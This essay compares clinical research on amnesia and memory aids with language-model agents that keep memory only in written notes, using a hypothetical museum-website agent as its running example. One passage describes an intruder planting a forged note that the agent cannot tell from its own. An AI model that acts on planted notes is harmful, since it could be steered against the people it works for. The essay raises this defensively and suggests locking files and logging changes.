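# What clinical research on amnesia and memory aids implies for AI agents that rely on notes

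## Anterograde amnesia and agents that rely on notes

Anterograde amnesia is the loss of the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events. It results from damage to structures deep in the brain, which can be caused by infection, lack of oxygen or surgery, for example. People with a severe form can converse, reason and draw on most of what they knew before the damage, but an hour after a meeting they may not know that it took place. Medicine cannot restore the lost ability, so clinicians have spent decades finding ways to compensate for it, including notebooks, diaries, pagers, smartphones and teaching methods that don't depend on recollection.

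Some AI systems seem to work under a similar constraint. A note-based agent is a language model that acts over many sessions, sometimes for days or weeks, without any change to the model itself. It carries information between sessions only as text that it writes and later reads. If the similarity to amnesia holds, clinical research could show which failures to expect from these agents and which remedies are worth trying. Whether it holds depends on the details of both the clinical cases and the agents.

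### H.M.

Henry Molaison (1926–2008), known in the scientific literature as H.M., had minor epileptic seizures from the age of ten and major ones from sixteen. By 27 he could no longer work. On 1 September 1953 the neurosurgeon William Beecher Scoville removed the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, an operation he had previously performed only on psychiatric patients. Molaison still had seizures afterward, but they incapacitated him less.

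*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that the operation had also damaged H.M.'s memory for recent events. In hospital he no longer recognised the staff and could not find his way to the bathroom. Ten months after his family moved to another house on the same street, he still had not learned the new address, though he knew the old one perfectly. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and got no better at them. He once ate lunch in front of Brenda Milner, the psychologist who examined him, and half an hour later could not name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten.

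His intelligence was intact. When Milner tested him in April 1955, he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, against 104 before the operation, but 67 on the matching memory scale. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, and he denied having spoken to anyone that day, although he had just been talking to another doctor. Scoville and Milner thought a casual observer would have taken him for a fairly normal man.

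Researchers needed decades to establish what Scoville had removed. He estimated that the removal reached 8 centimetres back from the tip of each temporal lobe, but brain scans in the 1990s showed that it reached a little over 5, according to Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*. The lesion included roughly the front half of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, along with most of the neighbouring amygdala and much of the surrounding cortex. After H.M.'s death, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014) examined the brain in thin slices and found that a significant amount of hippocampal tissue remained. They also found a small lesion in the left frontal lobe. H.M. is therefore a poor example of a man without a hippocampus, though popular accounts tend to present him as one. Damage to the hippocampus alone causes a milder amnesia than his,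 and Squire attributes the severity of H.M.'s amnesia to the additional loss of cortex beside the hippocampus.

### What he lost and what he kept

H.M.'s inability to retain anything after September 1953 was anterograde amnesia. He also had retrograde amnesia, a loss of memories from before the damage. At first this loss seemed to cover about three years, because he did not remember the death of a favourite uncle in 1950 but had vivid early memories. Researchers later showed him photographs of people who had become famous in different decades. He did badly on faces from the 1950s and 1960s, but matched or beat people his own age on faces from before his operation. Old memories must therefore be stored outside the tissue he had lost.

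The extent of H.M.'s retrograde loss is less certain than the early reports suggest. By the 1980s researchers estimated it at eleven years. At 76, he could not recount a single event from a particular time and place, even from childhood. Squire advises caution about the late results because scans from those years showed new damage to H.M.'s ageing brain, and memories that a person cannot refresh may fade.

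He also kept his working memory, the small amount of material a person can hold in mind at once. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M*, describe a 1966 experiment that shows its limit. Participants heard a string of digits as many times as they needed to say it back, and the experimenters then added a digit. Healthy people made their first errors at eight digits and, with repetition, reached as many as twenty. H.M. repeated six digits at the first attempt but could not repeat seven, even after 25 presentations of the same string. Another patient with similar brain damage, G.P., had a similarly abrupt limit. He could reproduce the positions of three objects on a table as quickly as anyone, but could not manage four in ten tries.

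H.M.'s forgetting depended much more on distraction than on elapsed time. He once remembered a three-digit number for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it continuously, but when his attention shifted, he forgot both the number and that there had been one. He forgot faces and abstract designs, which are hard to rehearse, in under a minute. Because attention shifts constantly in ordinary life, a person with this condition seems to forget everything as it happens. H.M. told his examiners that "every day is alone in itself".

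H.M. could no longer form declarative memories, which are memories of facts and events that a person can recall and state, and are what most people mean by "memory". His procedural memory survived. This is the kind of memory used in skilled performance, and it can improve without any recollection of practice. H.M. learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and at the end had no idea that he had ever done it before. Squire and Wixted add a difference that matters for anything in writing. A declarative memory is either true or false because it represents the world, while a skill or habit is a disposition to act in a certain way and is neither true nor false.

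Even H.M.'s loss of declarative memory was incomplete. He moved into a bungalow five years after his operation, and eight years later he drew an accurate floor plan of it from memory, presumably because he had walked through it thousands of times. Researchers have since described patients with more severe amnesia.

Another of Scoville's patients, D.C., was a doctor with an IQ of 122 after his operation. He showed the same pattern of memory loss as H.M. At Milner's request he drew a dog and an elephant, and half an hour later he did not recognise the drawings as his own.

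### An agent looks after a website

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a continuation, a small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training sets these weights, which give the model its command of English, its programming ability and its general knowledge. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so conversations do not change the model. Developers can train a model further and release a new version, but they do not do this overnight for each user.

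Any information specific to the current task must therefore be in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. In current models, the window can hold several books. To turn the model into an agent, developers place it inside an ordinary program that passes it text, runs the commands it writes, and adds the results to the context window. The model then computes its next step from the updated window.

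Suppose a small museum has such an agent look after its website for a week. On Monday morning the agent loads a page of standing instructions and a message from the museum's manager. She wants it to put the winter opening hours on the front page, speed up the ticket page, and remove the exhibition banner after the museum closes on Friday at five.

The agent finds an email in which a volunteer says that the museum closes at four in winter except on Fridays, and it updates the front page. The slow ticket page takes longer to fix. The agent reads server logs, tries several settings and finally switches off a plug-in that displays picture galleries. The page speeds up, but the log shows that a backup that had been slowing the whole server ended in the same minute, so switching off the plug-in may have made no difference. For now this hardly matters, because the log is still in the context window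 and the agent could reread it.

By midday the commands and logs have almost filled the window. The program now has the model summarize the morning, then replaces the full record with the summary. This step, called compaction, lets the agent continue when it would otherwise run out of room. The summary includes the fact that switching off the plug-in fixed the ticket page, but leaves out the backup.

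Before the session ends, the agent writes its notes. It keeps a main file, which the program loads at the start of every session, and separate files for particular parts of the site. On Monday evening the files contain three entries. The right-hand column of the table gives each entry's history, which is not in the files.

| File | Entry | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Winter hours: closes at four, Fridays at five. Front page updated. | A volunteer's email, which the agent did not check against the official timetable |
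| Main | Friday after five: take down the exhibition banner. | The manager's request |
| Tickets | Gallery plug-in slows the ticket page. Keep it off. | A guess from one trial, while a backup was ending |

Tuesday's session begins with the same weights and a fresh context window. The program loads the standing instructions, the main file and a new message from the manager, who has noticed a wrong price in the online gift shop. The model receives only the two entries in the main file about Monday's work. It can still explain how websites work as well as it could on Monday, but it has no record of the volunteer, the logs or the backup.

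The agent searches the other files for the word "shop" to see whether they hold anything useful. In this process, called retrieval, a search program looks for passages that match a query in wording or estimated meaning and copies them into the context window. On Tuesday it finds none, because the file about tickets does not mention the shop. The agent corrects the price. In the shop's settings, it learns that all product pictures run through the gallery plug-in, and it records this in a new file. The notes now contain an instruction to keep the plug-in off and an entry implying that the shop needs it on, but no session has yet had both in its context window.

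The banner has to wait until Friday. Every session will load the entry about it, but the entry cannot start a session at five o'clock, so something outside the notes has to do that.

In a longer job the agent might also rewrite its accounts of particular days into general lessons, such as a rule about which plug-ins to distrust. This is usually called note consolidation, but it shares only a name with memory consolidation, the slow process by which a brain stabilises its memories.

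### The comparison and the question it raises

Andrej Karpathy (2025), who previously directed AI work at Tesla, named anterograde amnesia as one of the cognitive deficits of language models in his keynote *Software Is Changing (Again)*. In a written version reproduced by Latent Space, he compared the model to a coworker with the condition. A new colleague, he said in the talk, gradually learns how an organisation works, consolidates that knowledge during sleep and in time becomes an expert. Language models don't do this by themselves. He likened the context window to working memory, which someone has to fill deliberately because the model does not get smarter with experience on the job.

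He meant this to explain language models to people who build things with them, and he illustrated it with the films *Memento* and *50 First Dates*, whose main characters repeatedly lose their recent memories. The hero of *Memento* comes closest to a note-based agent because he runs his life from photographs, notes and tattoos. The speaker presented no evidence from patients in the talk.

H.M.'s knowledge from before 1953 resembles what training has put into a model's weights, and the six digits he could hold in mind resemble a very small context window. In other respects the comparison fits badly. For instance, he could still learn a skill through practice, but practice does not change a model's fixed weights. A finding about patients may therefore apply to agents fully or only in part, or it may depend on something in the human brain that models lack.

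The museum's website shows why the difference matters in practice. The agent's notes already contain a time of unknown origin, a guess written as a fact, a task for Friday and two entries that belong together. Any of these could lead to a mistake later in the week. Some such failures may be compensable, meaning that better notes, prompts, training or outside help can remove them without too much effort or expense. Others may be fundamental, meaning that they would follow from having only loaded text to connect the present with the past, however well the agent writes and reads it. The manager can address compensable failures by changing how the agent works, but for fundamental ones she would have to decide what to entrust to it at all. The question is which failures are of which kind, and how far decades of work with amnesic patients can help to tell them apart.

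## When a finding about patients carries over to agents

Suppose clinicians find that people with amnesia make a certain mistake, and someone concludes that the agent looking after the museum's website will make it too. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The patients and the agent lack the same function.
2. The patients make the mistake because they lack this function, and not because of other damage to their brains.
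3. The agent has no other way to perform the function.

If any of these conditions is false, the agent may still make the mistake, but the finding about patients is no reason to expect it. Karpathy, for example, argued only that models and people with amnesia lack the same thing.

### Testing the premises

The most obvious similarity between patients and agents is that neither can remember one day's events the next day without outside help. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent without stored records starts every episode as if it were the first. Similarly, half an hour after having lunch with Milner, H.M. did not remember it.

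Planning is harder to classify. Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., was a Canadian who could form no new memories after a motorcycle accident in 1981. Lemonick reports in *Forgotten, but Not Gone* that K.C. could not describe the coming week in any more detail than the past one. Patients with damage like H.M.'s have great trouble with open-ended problems, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood, apparently because healthy people solve them by imagining scenes based on what they remember. Without any notes, a language model can write a detailed plan for meeting the neighbours by drawing on its training. The museum's agent needs a note to know that the exhibition closes on Friday, but not to work out how to take down a banner. The agent lacks only part of what these patients lack, so their poor planning is weak evidence about agents.

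H.M. was always slower than other people at movement tasks, for a reason separate from his amnesia. Corkin (2002), in *What's new with the amnesic patient H.M.?*, attributed the slowness to a shrunken cerebellum, a well-known side effect of his epilepsy drug, and noted that other amnesic patients typically show no such signs. His slowness therefore has no bearing on agents.

It is less clear whether findings about confabulation, a false account of the past given in good faith, carry over to agents. Many patients who confabulate have damage to the frontal lobes as well as amnesia, so the missing memory may explain only part of what they do. The usual definition of amnesia, as quoted in *Disorders of memory* (2002), allows for other impairments, since it requires only that memory and learning be affected "out of all proportion to other cognitive functions". Patients with extra damage can still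 provide useful evidence. K.C.'s damage was widespread, but Black, Moscovitch and Rosenbaum still found fairly clean divisions between what he had lost and what he had kept. The best way to check whether memory loss explains a mistake is to see whether patients without the extra damage make it too.

The last premise is that the agent has no substitute for the missing memory. This is true when nobody kept a record. If Monday's summary left out the backup and the server has since deleted its logs, the agent cannot find out on Tuesday that a backup was running. But it can easily write down in a file the seven digits that H.M. could not retain.

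Many cases lie between these. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that an external aid often changes the task rather than the underlying ability. A shopping list lets someone recognise what to buy instead of having to recall it, which is easier, and an agent's stored notes work in the same way. But the agent has to find a note before it can recognise it as relevant. It might well have seen that the entry about the gallery plug-in was relevant to the shop, but its search for "shop" didn't bring the entry up.

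### Fundamental, compensable and in between

Even when all three premises hold, someone may be able to prevent the failure. Notation from Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, helps to say when. They write θ for a model's weights and C for the text in its context window, so the probability of a continuation X is P(X | θ, C). The past enters this formula only through θ and C. If two different pasts leave the same weights and the same loaded text, the agent will behave the same way after both, apart from chance, so it cannot reliably take the right action when the two pasts call for different ones.

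We can therefore test a failure by asking whether better notes would have separated two pasts that the agent confuses. On Monday, the agent blamed the gallery plug-in after a single trial, but it would have written exactly the same entry after five careful trials. One more line in the notes, recording how many trials it ran and what else was happening on the server, would separate the two cases, so this failure is compensable.

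If an intruder wrote the entry in the agent's style, with a convincing account of five trials, the agent couldn't tell from the text alone that the entry wasn't its own. The agent could mark its own entries with a password, but an intruder who can read everything the agent reads can copy the password. Anything else the agent writes to show that a note is its own has the same weakness, so the failure is fundamental. The museum might be able to prevent nearly all the harm, without fixing this failure, by locking the files or having a separate program record every change.

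Other failures fall between these, in that notes cannot remove them but a change to the weights could. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. Someone who has only written down a lesson must consult her diary to use it, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson always has it with her. An agent with fixed weights is always like the person who depends on the diary. Its notes may make it much better at its job, but it loses what it gained from a note when that note is missing.

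Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many notes such an agent would need. Suppose a field has 100 concepts, and every task combines two of them according to a rule that the model did not learn in training. There are 4,950 possible pairs. The agent gets a pair right if its notes contain the answer, and otherwise has to reason from the examples it has. If that reasoning is right at most 60% of the time, the agent needs notes on at least three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700, to be right 90% of the time overall. With 200 concepts it needs about 14,900, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. A suitable learner that changes its weights can instead learn the rule, and the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is.

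The result depends heavily on the 60%. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples in its context window and reach 90% that way, the theorem no longer applies, as Xu and colleagues accept. Large models can often do this. Existing comparisons between notes and training have produced conflicting results, and Xu and colleagues did not run a matched experiment on a leading model. They would consider their performance claim refuted in any field where an agent with fixed weights consistently matched one with changeable weights on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. So it is unclear how often agents fail in this intermediate way in practice. For the museum's manager, such a failure is as lasting as a fundamental one until a developer retrains the model. If retraining is cheap enough, the failure becomes compensable.

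### How agents differ from patients

Besides the extra brain damage of some patients, one difference that affects what carries over is how much material an agent can take into account at once. H.M. could hold six digits in mind. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an experiment on an agent with fixed weights, each simulated day contained 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much as an American reads or hears in a day. Each night the model read that day's full transcript before editing its notes. A patient has to write things down before the next distraction, so findings about that time pressure have little bearing on an agent within a session. However, Xu and colleagues cite a finding that some models with room for 128,000 tokens used only about 20,000 effectively.

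The agent in this experiment also read its entire memory at the start of every day. Nobody can make a patient do that, and some patients see no need for notes. Lonni Sue Johnson, an artist with severe amnesia after a brain infection, told Lemonick more than once that she thought her memory was pretty good. A program can load the notes even if the model wouldn't have looked for them, and can add a reminder that the model has no other record of earlier sessions. As long as the notes fit in the context window, it should be easy to prevent agents from making the mistakes that patients make because they don't check their notes.

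Another difference is that an agent's history can be copied, whereas a patient cannot live through the same days twice. The experimenters gave the agent the same three ten-day histories under every condition so that they could compare the effects of different treatments of its memory. Developers can also retrain a model, but clinicians cannot repair a damaged hippocampus.

Unlike agents, patients can still learn skills, so a remedy that relies on practice may work for them but fail for agents.

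### What work a person with dense amnesia could do

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, imagined a patient with severe, or "dense", anterograde amnesia to judge what work agents could do if they remembered nothing new. The patient has plenty of knowledge and skill, and could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. But almost every job has details that people learn as they go, and even data entry goes better once the worker recognises the common errors. An ordinary employee needs to hear only once that two fields tend to get swapped, but for the amnesic worker, someone has to add this and every other special case to the instructions. Herd had heard that developers found guiding agents this way just as maddening as supervising such a worker would be. He concluded that developers had a strong economic reason to give agents memory, and he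 thought memory would also affect the agents' alignment.

A real case comes close to the imagined one. *Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (Duff, Wszalek and colleagues, 2008) describes "Angie", who had profound amnesia after a head injury in 1985 but an IQ of 126. According to Lemonick, she later worked successfully as a project manager at an educational testing company, though she had no idea what kind of projects she managed when someone asked. She relied on extensive notes, colour-coded folders and a heavily annotated calendar, and kept the same information in more than one place. In staff meetings she had her subordinates report one by one, took notes and repeated what they had told her, and they thought she was being an attentive boss.

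Angie shows that a person with dense amnesia can do demanding office work, at least when she writes her own notes, whereas Herd's imagined worker had only instructions. But her success does not show that notes are enough. Duff and colleagues found no comparable case in the literature, and keeping up appearances exhausted her, and she retired early. She also learned some things without notes. She practised the drive to the supermarket until she knew it, although she couldn't have managed a detour, and she was wary of one colleague without being able to explain why. An agent with fixed weights wouldn't get tired, but it would have to manage without such learning.

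When Herd wrote in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory, but the agent in *Can an LLM dream?* does so every night. His argument is therefore less relevant to whether agents can keep a job than to what a worker learns that never gets into the notes.

### The Korsakoff comparison and the case against it

In *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), the physician Natangelo compares language models with a different group of patients and asks whether an AI system remains the same conversation partner over time. He sets five requirements: the system must keep important facts available, hold on to its goals, correct its errors permanently, keep its views and style stable, and stay in its role. The test is so far a conceptual framework, with no procedure or pass mark.

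Natangelo compares systems that fall short with people who have Korsakoff syndrome, a chronic memory disorder that usually follows long alcohol misuse and a lack of vitamin B1. People with the syndrome speak fluently but retain little, lose track of the order of events, and may unknowingly fill gaps with plausible stories. Natangelo sees a similar pattern in language models, though he limits the comparison to function and leaves aside subjective experience. He doesn't think adding notes solves the problem, because he thinks rereading a diary every few seconds is no sign of memory. He considers it unlikely that a system without a lasting internal state could ever pass, but he leaves the question open.

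The comparison is sound for retention. Beyond that, it is harder to make because, as with other patients who confabulate, lost memory may not be the only cause of Korsakoff patients' symptoms. The causes of a model's errors are also uncertain. In Natangelo's hypothetical example, an assistant's saved notes record that the user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant suggests aspirin. The user objects and mentions the favism, and the assistant then suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that carries the same warning. Amnesia can't explain the second suggestion, because the user's objection was still in the conversation.

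The strongest argument against learning from patients at all is that an agent's failures can look like amnesia but have other causes. A model may invent a detail because its training favoured plausible text, overlook a fact in its context window, or change its answer when a user pushes back. A developer who mistakes any of these for amnesia will spend time improving notes that did not cause the problem. Developers can also run many copies of the agent and observe what goes wrong, which seems a better guide than studying a few people with brain damage.

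Most of this is right, which is why the premises need checking separately for each kind of failure. But some clinical findings are more about written records than about brains. A wrong address in a notebook will mislead any reader with nothing else to go on. Researchers also design experiments only for the questions they have thought to ask. Angie had lived with her amnesia for more than twenty years when Duff and colleagues described her, while the simulated histories in *Can an LLM dream?* lasted ten days. Long experience of running a job and a household from notes can suggest which failures to look for, and experiments on agents can then test whether they occur.

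### When notes count as memory

Some philosophers would say that notes can do more than stand in for memory. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga remembers the address without notes. People would agree that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he looked it up. His notebook does for him what memory does for her, and it shouldn't matter that it lies outside his head. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but walks to 51st Street because his notebook lists that address by mistake.

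Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he accepts that information automatically. He also consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook, though they are less sure that this last feature is necessary.

By these standards, the museum agent's main file is a good candidate for memory. The program loads it every session, so it is more reliably available than Otto's notebook, which he cannot use in the shower. The file about tickets is a weaker candidate, because on Tuesday the agent acted without it. Accepting entries automatically makes the agent's notes more like memory, but it also lets an intruder steer the agent by adding an entry. If the manager tells the agent to check every entry before acting on it, its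 notes become safer but less like Otto's. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a tampered notebook, but do not say definitively whether Otto would believe the new entry.

Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, objects that Otto's notebook does not do the same job as Inga's memory. When Inga remembers something, she reconstructs it in light of her present situation and feels more or less confident about it. Reconstruction makes her fallible, but she can tell from her confidence when to be careful. In the notebook, a lunch from five years ago looks just as certain as the museum's address. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Otto can write "not sure" beside an entry, and an agent can do the same. Popple's objection still partly holds, because recording doubt takes a separate step, whereas Inga feels it as she remembers. The agent's entry about the gallery plug-in began as a guess. Unless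 the agent recorded that on Monday, the entry will give Tuesday's session no reason to doubt it.

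## What notebooks, diaries and smartphones restored for amnesic patients

Clinicians who treat memory loss can try to restore the patient's memory, or they can compensate for the loss by helping her manage her day despite it. A notebook compensates without improving her memory, so her difficulties return when she doesn't have the notebook with her. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) reviews the evidence for both approaches in people with strokes and head injuries, and the evidence for restoration is much weaker.

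### Exercises for a damaged memory

For a long time, attempts to restore memory relied on drills. Patients repeatedly learned word lists or recalled paragraphs, on the theory that exercise would strengthen a damaged memory. Gopi and colleagues describe a trial that compared three groups of people with impaired memory. One group learned strategies for remembering, another practised memory tasks and games, and the third had no training. Both trained groups said afterwards that their memory had improved and that they worried about it less. But on objective tests only the strategy group did better, while the practice group scored about the same as the untrained group.

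Patients can sincerely report a benefit that tests do not confirm, which is a reason to judge any memory aid by what people can do with it. Other studies of memory drills had similar results, and researchers now often use drills as the comparison treatment when testing other treatments.

Computer programs have done somewhat better. In one eight-week study, people with brain injuries trained with software that adjusted the difficulty to each person and gave immediate feedback. They improved more on tests of attention and memory than people who did similar exercises on paper. Stroke survivors who used the commercial brain-training program Lumosity for eight weeks made limited gains, and only on tests that resembled the games. There is little evidence that the gains from either kind of program carry over to daily life.

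It is still uncertain whether retraining works. Many of the studies were small, and systematic reviews of memory rehabilitation after stroke, head injury and multiple sclerosis have found too little evidence to support or reject it. There is more reason to doubt it for severe amnesia, because the brain cannot replace dead neurons. Retraining has to work through new connections among the surviving ones, and a patient like H.M. has lost much of the tissue where those connections would form.

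### Six months with a notebook

Using a memory aid is itself a memory task. Someone with a notebook has to remember to write in it, remember later that it exists, and find the right page. People with memory problems forget to record things and to look at what they have recorded, so those who need aids most tend to have the most trouble using them. Pagers and alarms solve part of this problem by prompting the person at the right moment.

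In the 1980s, the rehabilitation specialists Sohlberg and Mateer concluded that therapists should teach notebook use systematically, like any other skill. Bergquist (2020), a psychologist at the Mayo Clinic, describes the three stages of their method in teaching slides. In the first, acquisition, the patient learns the name, purpose and use of each section of the notebook, such as things to do, the day's schedule, contacts and a log of what has happened. The therapist uses errorless learning, which prevents wrong guesses, and spaced retrieval, which means asking for the same answer after longer and longer intervals. In the second, application, the patient uses the notebook for practical tasks in the clinic, with cues and feedback. In the third, adaptation, the patient uses it in everyday settings.

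Sohlberg and Mateer's patient was a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits. His notebook included sections for his daily activities, appointments, transport, people's names and his feelings. After six months of intensive training, he used it independently. His memory and ability to learn remained as profoundly impaired as before, but the notebook compensated enough that he needed little help with everyday tasks and got more done at work. This is a single case, and Gopi and colleagues found little information on how much training people generally need.

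A shorter programme can leave a patient far from independent. Sousa (2017), in *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit*, describes V.J.A., a 57-year-old Brazilian farmer whose memory failed after a series of abdominal operations and severe malnutrition. His symptoms fitted Korsakoff syndrome. He could repeat a little of a short story immediately after hearing it, but none of it later. He wept over his parents' deaths as if they had just happened, although they had died years before his illness. He attended a month-long rehabilitation programme that included twelve individual one-hour sessions. Staff went through the calendar with him every day after breakfast, drew up a weekly timetable and encouraged him to use an appointment book.

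V.J.A. improved with repetition, but he still needed someone to remind him to carry out his activities. His wife took on this role, and Sousa considers her the main element of the rehabilitation. He differed from Sohlberg and Mateer's patient in too many ways to isolate the reason for their different outcomes. He was much older, had milder problems with planning as well as amnesia, and received a fraction of the training. He also did not retake the original memory tests, so the evidence for his improvement comes from his behaviour during the programme.

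### RR and the test of taking the phone away

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a memory aid helped, since patients also recover on their own, get used to the tests or respond to attention. In *Compensating for anterograde amnesia*, Svoboda and Richards (2009) taught a woman, RR, to use a commercial smartphone after the surgical removal of a brain cyst impaired her memory. They addressed the problem with an A1-B1-A2-B2 design. By convention, the patient goes without the aid in A1, gets it in B1, gives it up in A2 and gets it back in B2.

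If she is recovering on her own, she should keep improving in the second A period, after the phone is taken away. If the phone accounts for the change, her lapses should increase in that period and fall again in the second B period. This design suits an aid that compensates for memory loss, which should help only while she has it. It would be a poor test of a cure, because a patient cured in the first B period would stay cured.

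RR's memory functioning improved on both objective and qualitative measures. She also found uses for the phone beyond her training, in a wide range of everyday situations, although patients often fail to apply what they learned in a clinic to anything else. Svoboda and Richards attribute the training's success to its use of forms of learning that survive severe amnesia. Later studies by Svoboda and others found that phones and pocket computers had lasting benefits for other patients with moderate or severe impairments.

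### A.V.'s calendar

A.V., the most impressive user of a memory aid in the literature, had no formal training with it. He was a 20-year-old American in his first semester of college when a herpes virus infected his brain and destroyed nearly all of the hippocampus and much of the neighbouring tissue on both sides. For several months he did not recognise his close friends and family, and in the early years he needed constant supervision even to prepare a meal or choose clothes to suit the weather.

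Researchers studied him about eight to ten years after the infection and described his case in 2023. His IQ was 115, but his delayed memory index, which measures what a person retains after twenty or thirty minutes, was 42. The average on both scales is 100. The 73-point gap was larger than that of any patient the researchers compared him with, including H.M. On several tests he recalled nothing after the delay. When they read him the same sixteen words five times, he recalled six after the first reading and five after the last.

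The researchers gave him these tests without his phone and with his mother out of the room. His life outside the laboratory looked very different. He lived alone in a house a block from his mother's and worked about 30 hours a week at two jobs, one on a landscaping and cleaning crew and one in catering. Three days a week he played a ball game at the community centre. He had driven for over a decade without a reported accident or ticket. When two of the researchers visited him for a week, he drove them ten miles home from a day trip without a map or satellite navigation. His life seemed normal to them, which is rare for anyone with such damage.

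At first, A.V. wrote himself reminders on sticky notes. It took him two years to return to his computer, which he then used to keep track of tasks and events. He switched to smartphones when they became available and had owned four by the time of the study. With his permission, the researchers recorded his use of the latest one for 100 days in 2019.

| What A.V. did with his phone | Average per day |
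|---|---|
| Checked the phone | 103 times |
| Opened the calendar | about 84 times |
| Opened text messages | about 84 times |
| Played solitaire | about 5 times |
| Used the phone in total | 3 hours 21 minutes |

Given that he slept about six hours a night, he opened the calendar roughly once every thirteen minutes while awake. Its notifications alerted him to upcoming activities and prompted him to start them. He also seemed to keep a running diary there, addressed to his later self, although the researchers had not yet examined its contents. Most of his text messages were to or from his mother, who also checked his calendar with him for mistakes. The researchers had expected him to photograph his days to make up for his memory loss, but he rarely used the camera. They suggest that his orderly life may give him little reason to take photos.

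To explain A.V.'s success, the researchers compared him with other patients who had similar damage. None had been able to live alone or hold a regular job. Several also had devoted families and good care, so these could not explain the difference. The researchers thought A.V.'s fluency with digital technology set him apart. He had grown up with video games and excelled at computer science in school, so he didn't have to learn what a computer was for after he had lost the ability to remember explanations. He could learn to operate each new phone through procedural memory, which a mirror-tracing test had shown to be intact. He could then rely on the phone's calendar for what his hippocampus would otherwise have done. The researchers also credit his intelligence and his mother's persistent care.

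This account is plausible, but one case can't establish it. Unlike RR's study, A.V.'s didn't test what happened when the aid was taken away for a few weeks. Counting how often he opened his phone's calendar shows that he relied on it, but not how many appointments he would have missed without it. He had other advantages as well. He remembered his life before the infection almost normally, whereas the patients in the comparison had lost years or decades, and he still lived in the area where he grew up and kept to a predictable week. Many of the other patients also fell ill before smartphones were available. Angie, the project manager, used folders and a paper calendar instead of a smartphone. Her damage came from a head injury, so her case isn't a direct counterexample, but it suggests that the habit of writing everything down matters at least as much as the device.

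### A diary its owner did not believe

In March 1985 the same kind of infection left Clive Wearing, an eminent English musician in his forties, with a memory span of seconds. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes how Wearing, desperate to hold on to something, began a journal, first on scraps of paper and then in a notebook. Every few minutes he recorded the time and the fact that he was now awake. He would write that he was "properly" awake, then four minutes later that he was "finally" awake, and twenty minutes later that he was "completely" awake. One entry reads, "I awoke for the first time, despite my previous claims." He crossed that out too and wrote another. The journal soon ran to hundreds of nearly identical pages, and by the time Sacks visited him twenty years after the infection, Wearing had filled scores of volumes.

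Wearing always had the notebook within reach, and he both wrote in it and read it. He recognised the handwriting as his own, according to *clive wearing* (2012), in The Isis, an Oxford student magazine. But when asked about the earlier entries, he insisted he had been unconscious when he wrote them.

Sacks points out that other people with amnesia can infer from an empty coffee cup, or from diary entries in their own handwriting, that they must have been doing something they cannot recall. Wearing instead concluded each time that he had only just woken. Given that certainty, it was consistent for him to cross out the old entries, in which he had already recorded waking for the first time.

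It is not clear why he was so certain. Sacks thought that Wearing's perceptions vanished so fast that he had hardly any room to think. *Prominent and persistent loss of past awareness in amnesia* (2008), a later paper on the case, lists delusion, impaired consciousness and a way of coping as possible explanations in its subtitle. Wilson and Wearing (1995), in *Prisoner of Consciousness*, reported that the belief had lasted more than eight years. They also found that he had lost memories from almost his whole life and much of his general knowledge. Sacks suspected some damage to his frontal lobes.

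Because of this wider damage, Wearing's case is weak evidence that amnesia itself makes people distrust their notes. A.V.'s case is good evidence that it doesn't have to, since he retained almost nothing on the tests but acted on his calendar all day. The two men also wrote different kinds of notes. A.V.'s calendar listed things to do, such as being at work at nine, and nothing he experienced at the time contradicted it. Wearing's entries were claims about his own past consciousness, and each conflicted with the strongest impression he had. He might have accepted a note that lunch was at one. But his diary shows that people can have access to a record, read it often and recognise it as their own, and the record can still fail because they reject its contents.

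### Who uses memory aids well

Case studies feature unusual people, so it helps to look at who uses memory aids successfully in a larger group. In *Who makes good use of memory aids?*, Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003) interviewed 101 people with memory problems after brain injury, along with their carers. Most relied on simple aids such as calendars, wall charts and notebooks, and few had an electronic organiser. Age, time since the injury, the number of aids used before it and attention test scores best predicted how much people used aids; the severity of the memory damage was not among these four predictors.

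People in the survey who used more aids were also more independent. The survey can't show whether the aids made them so, because someone with good attention may be better both at keeping a diary and at living alone.

About ten years later, Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues (2015), in *Technological Memory Aid Use by People with Acquired Brain Injury*, repeated the survey by post with 81 people in Scotland. Mobile phone reminders had become much more common (38% used them), but paper aids were still far more common, with 77% keeping a diary and 79% using a calendar. Again, younger people and those who had used more aids before their injury used more after it. The increase in phone use is more striking because these participants were on average more than ten years older than those in the first survey. Both surveys are consistent with A.V. having benefited from habits he formed before he fell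 ill.

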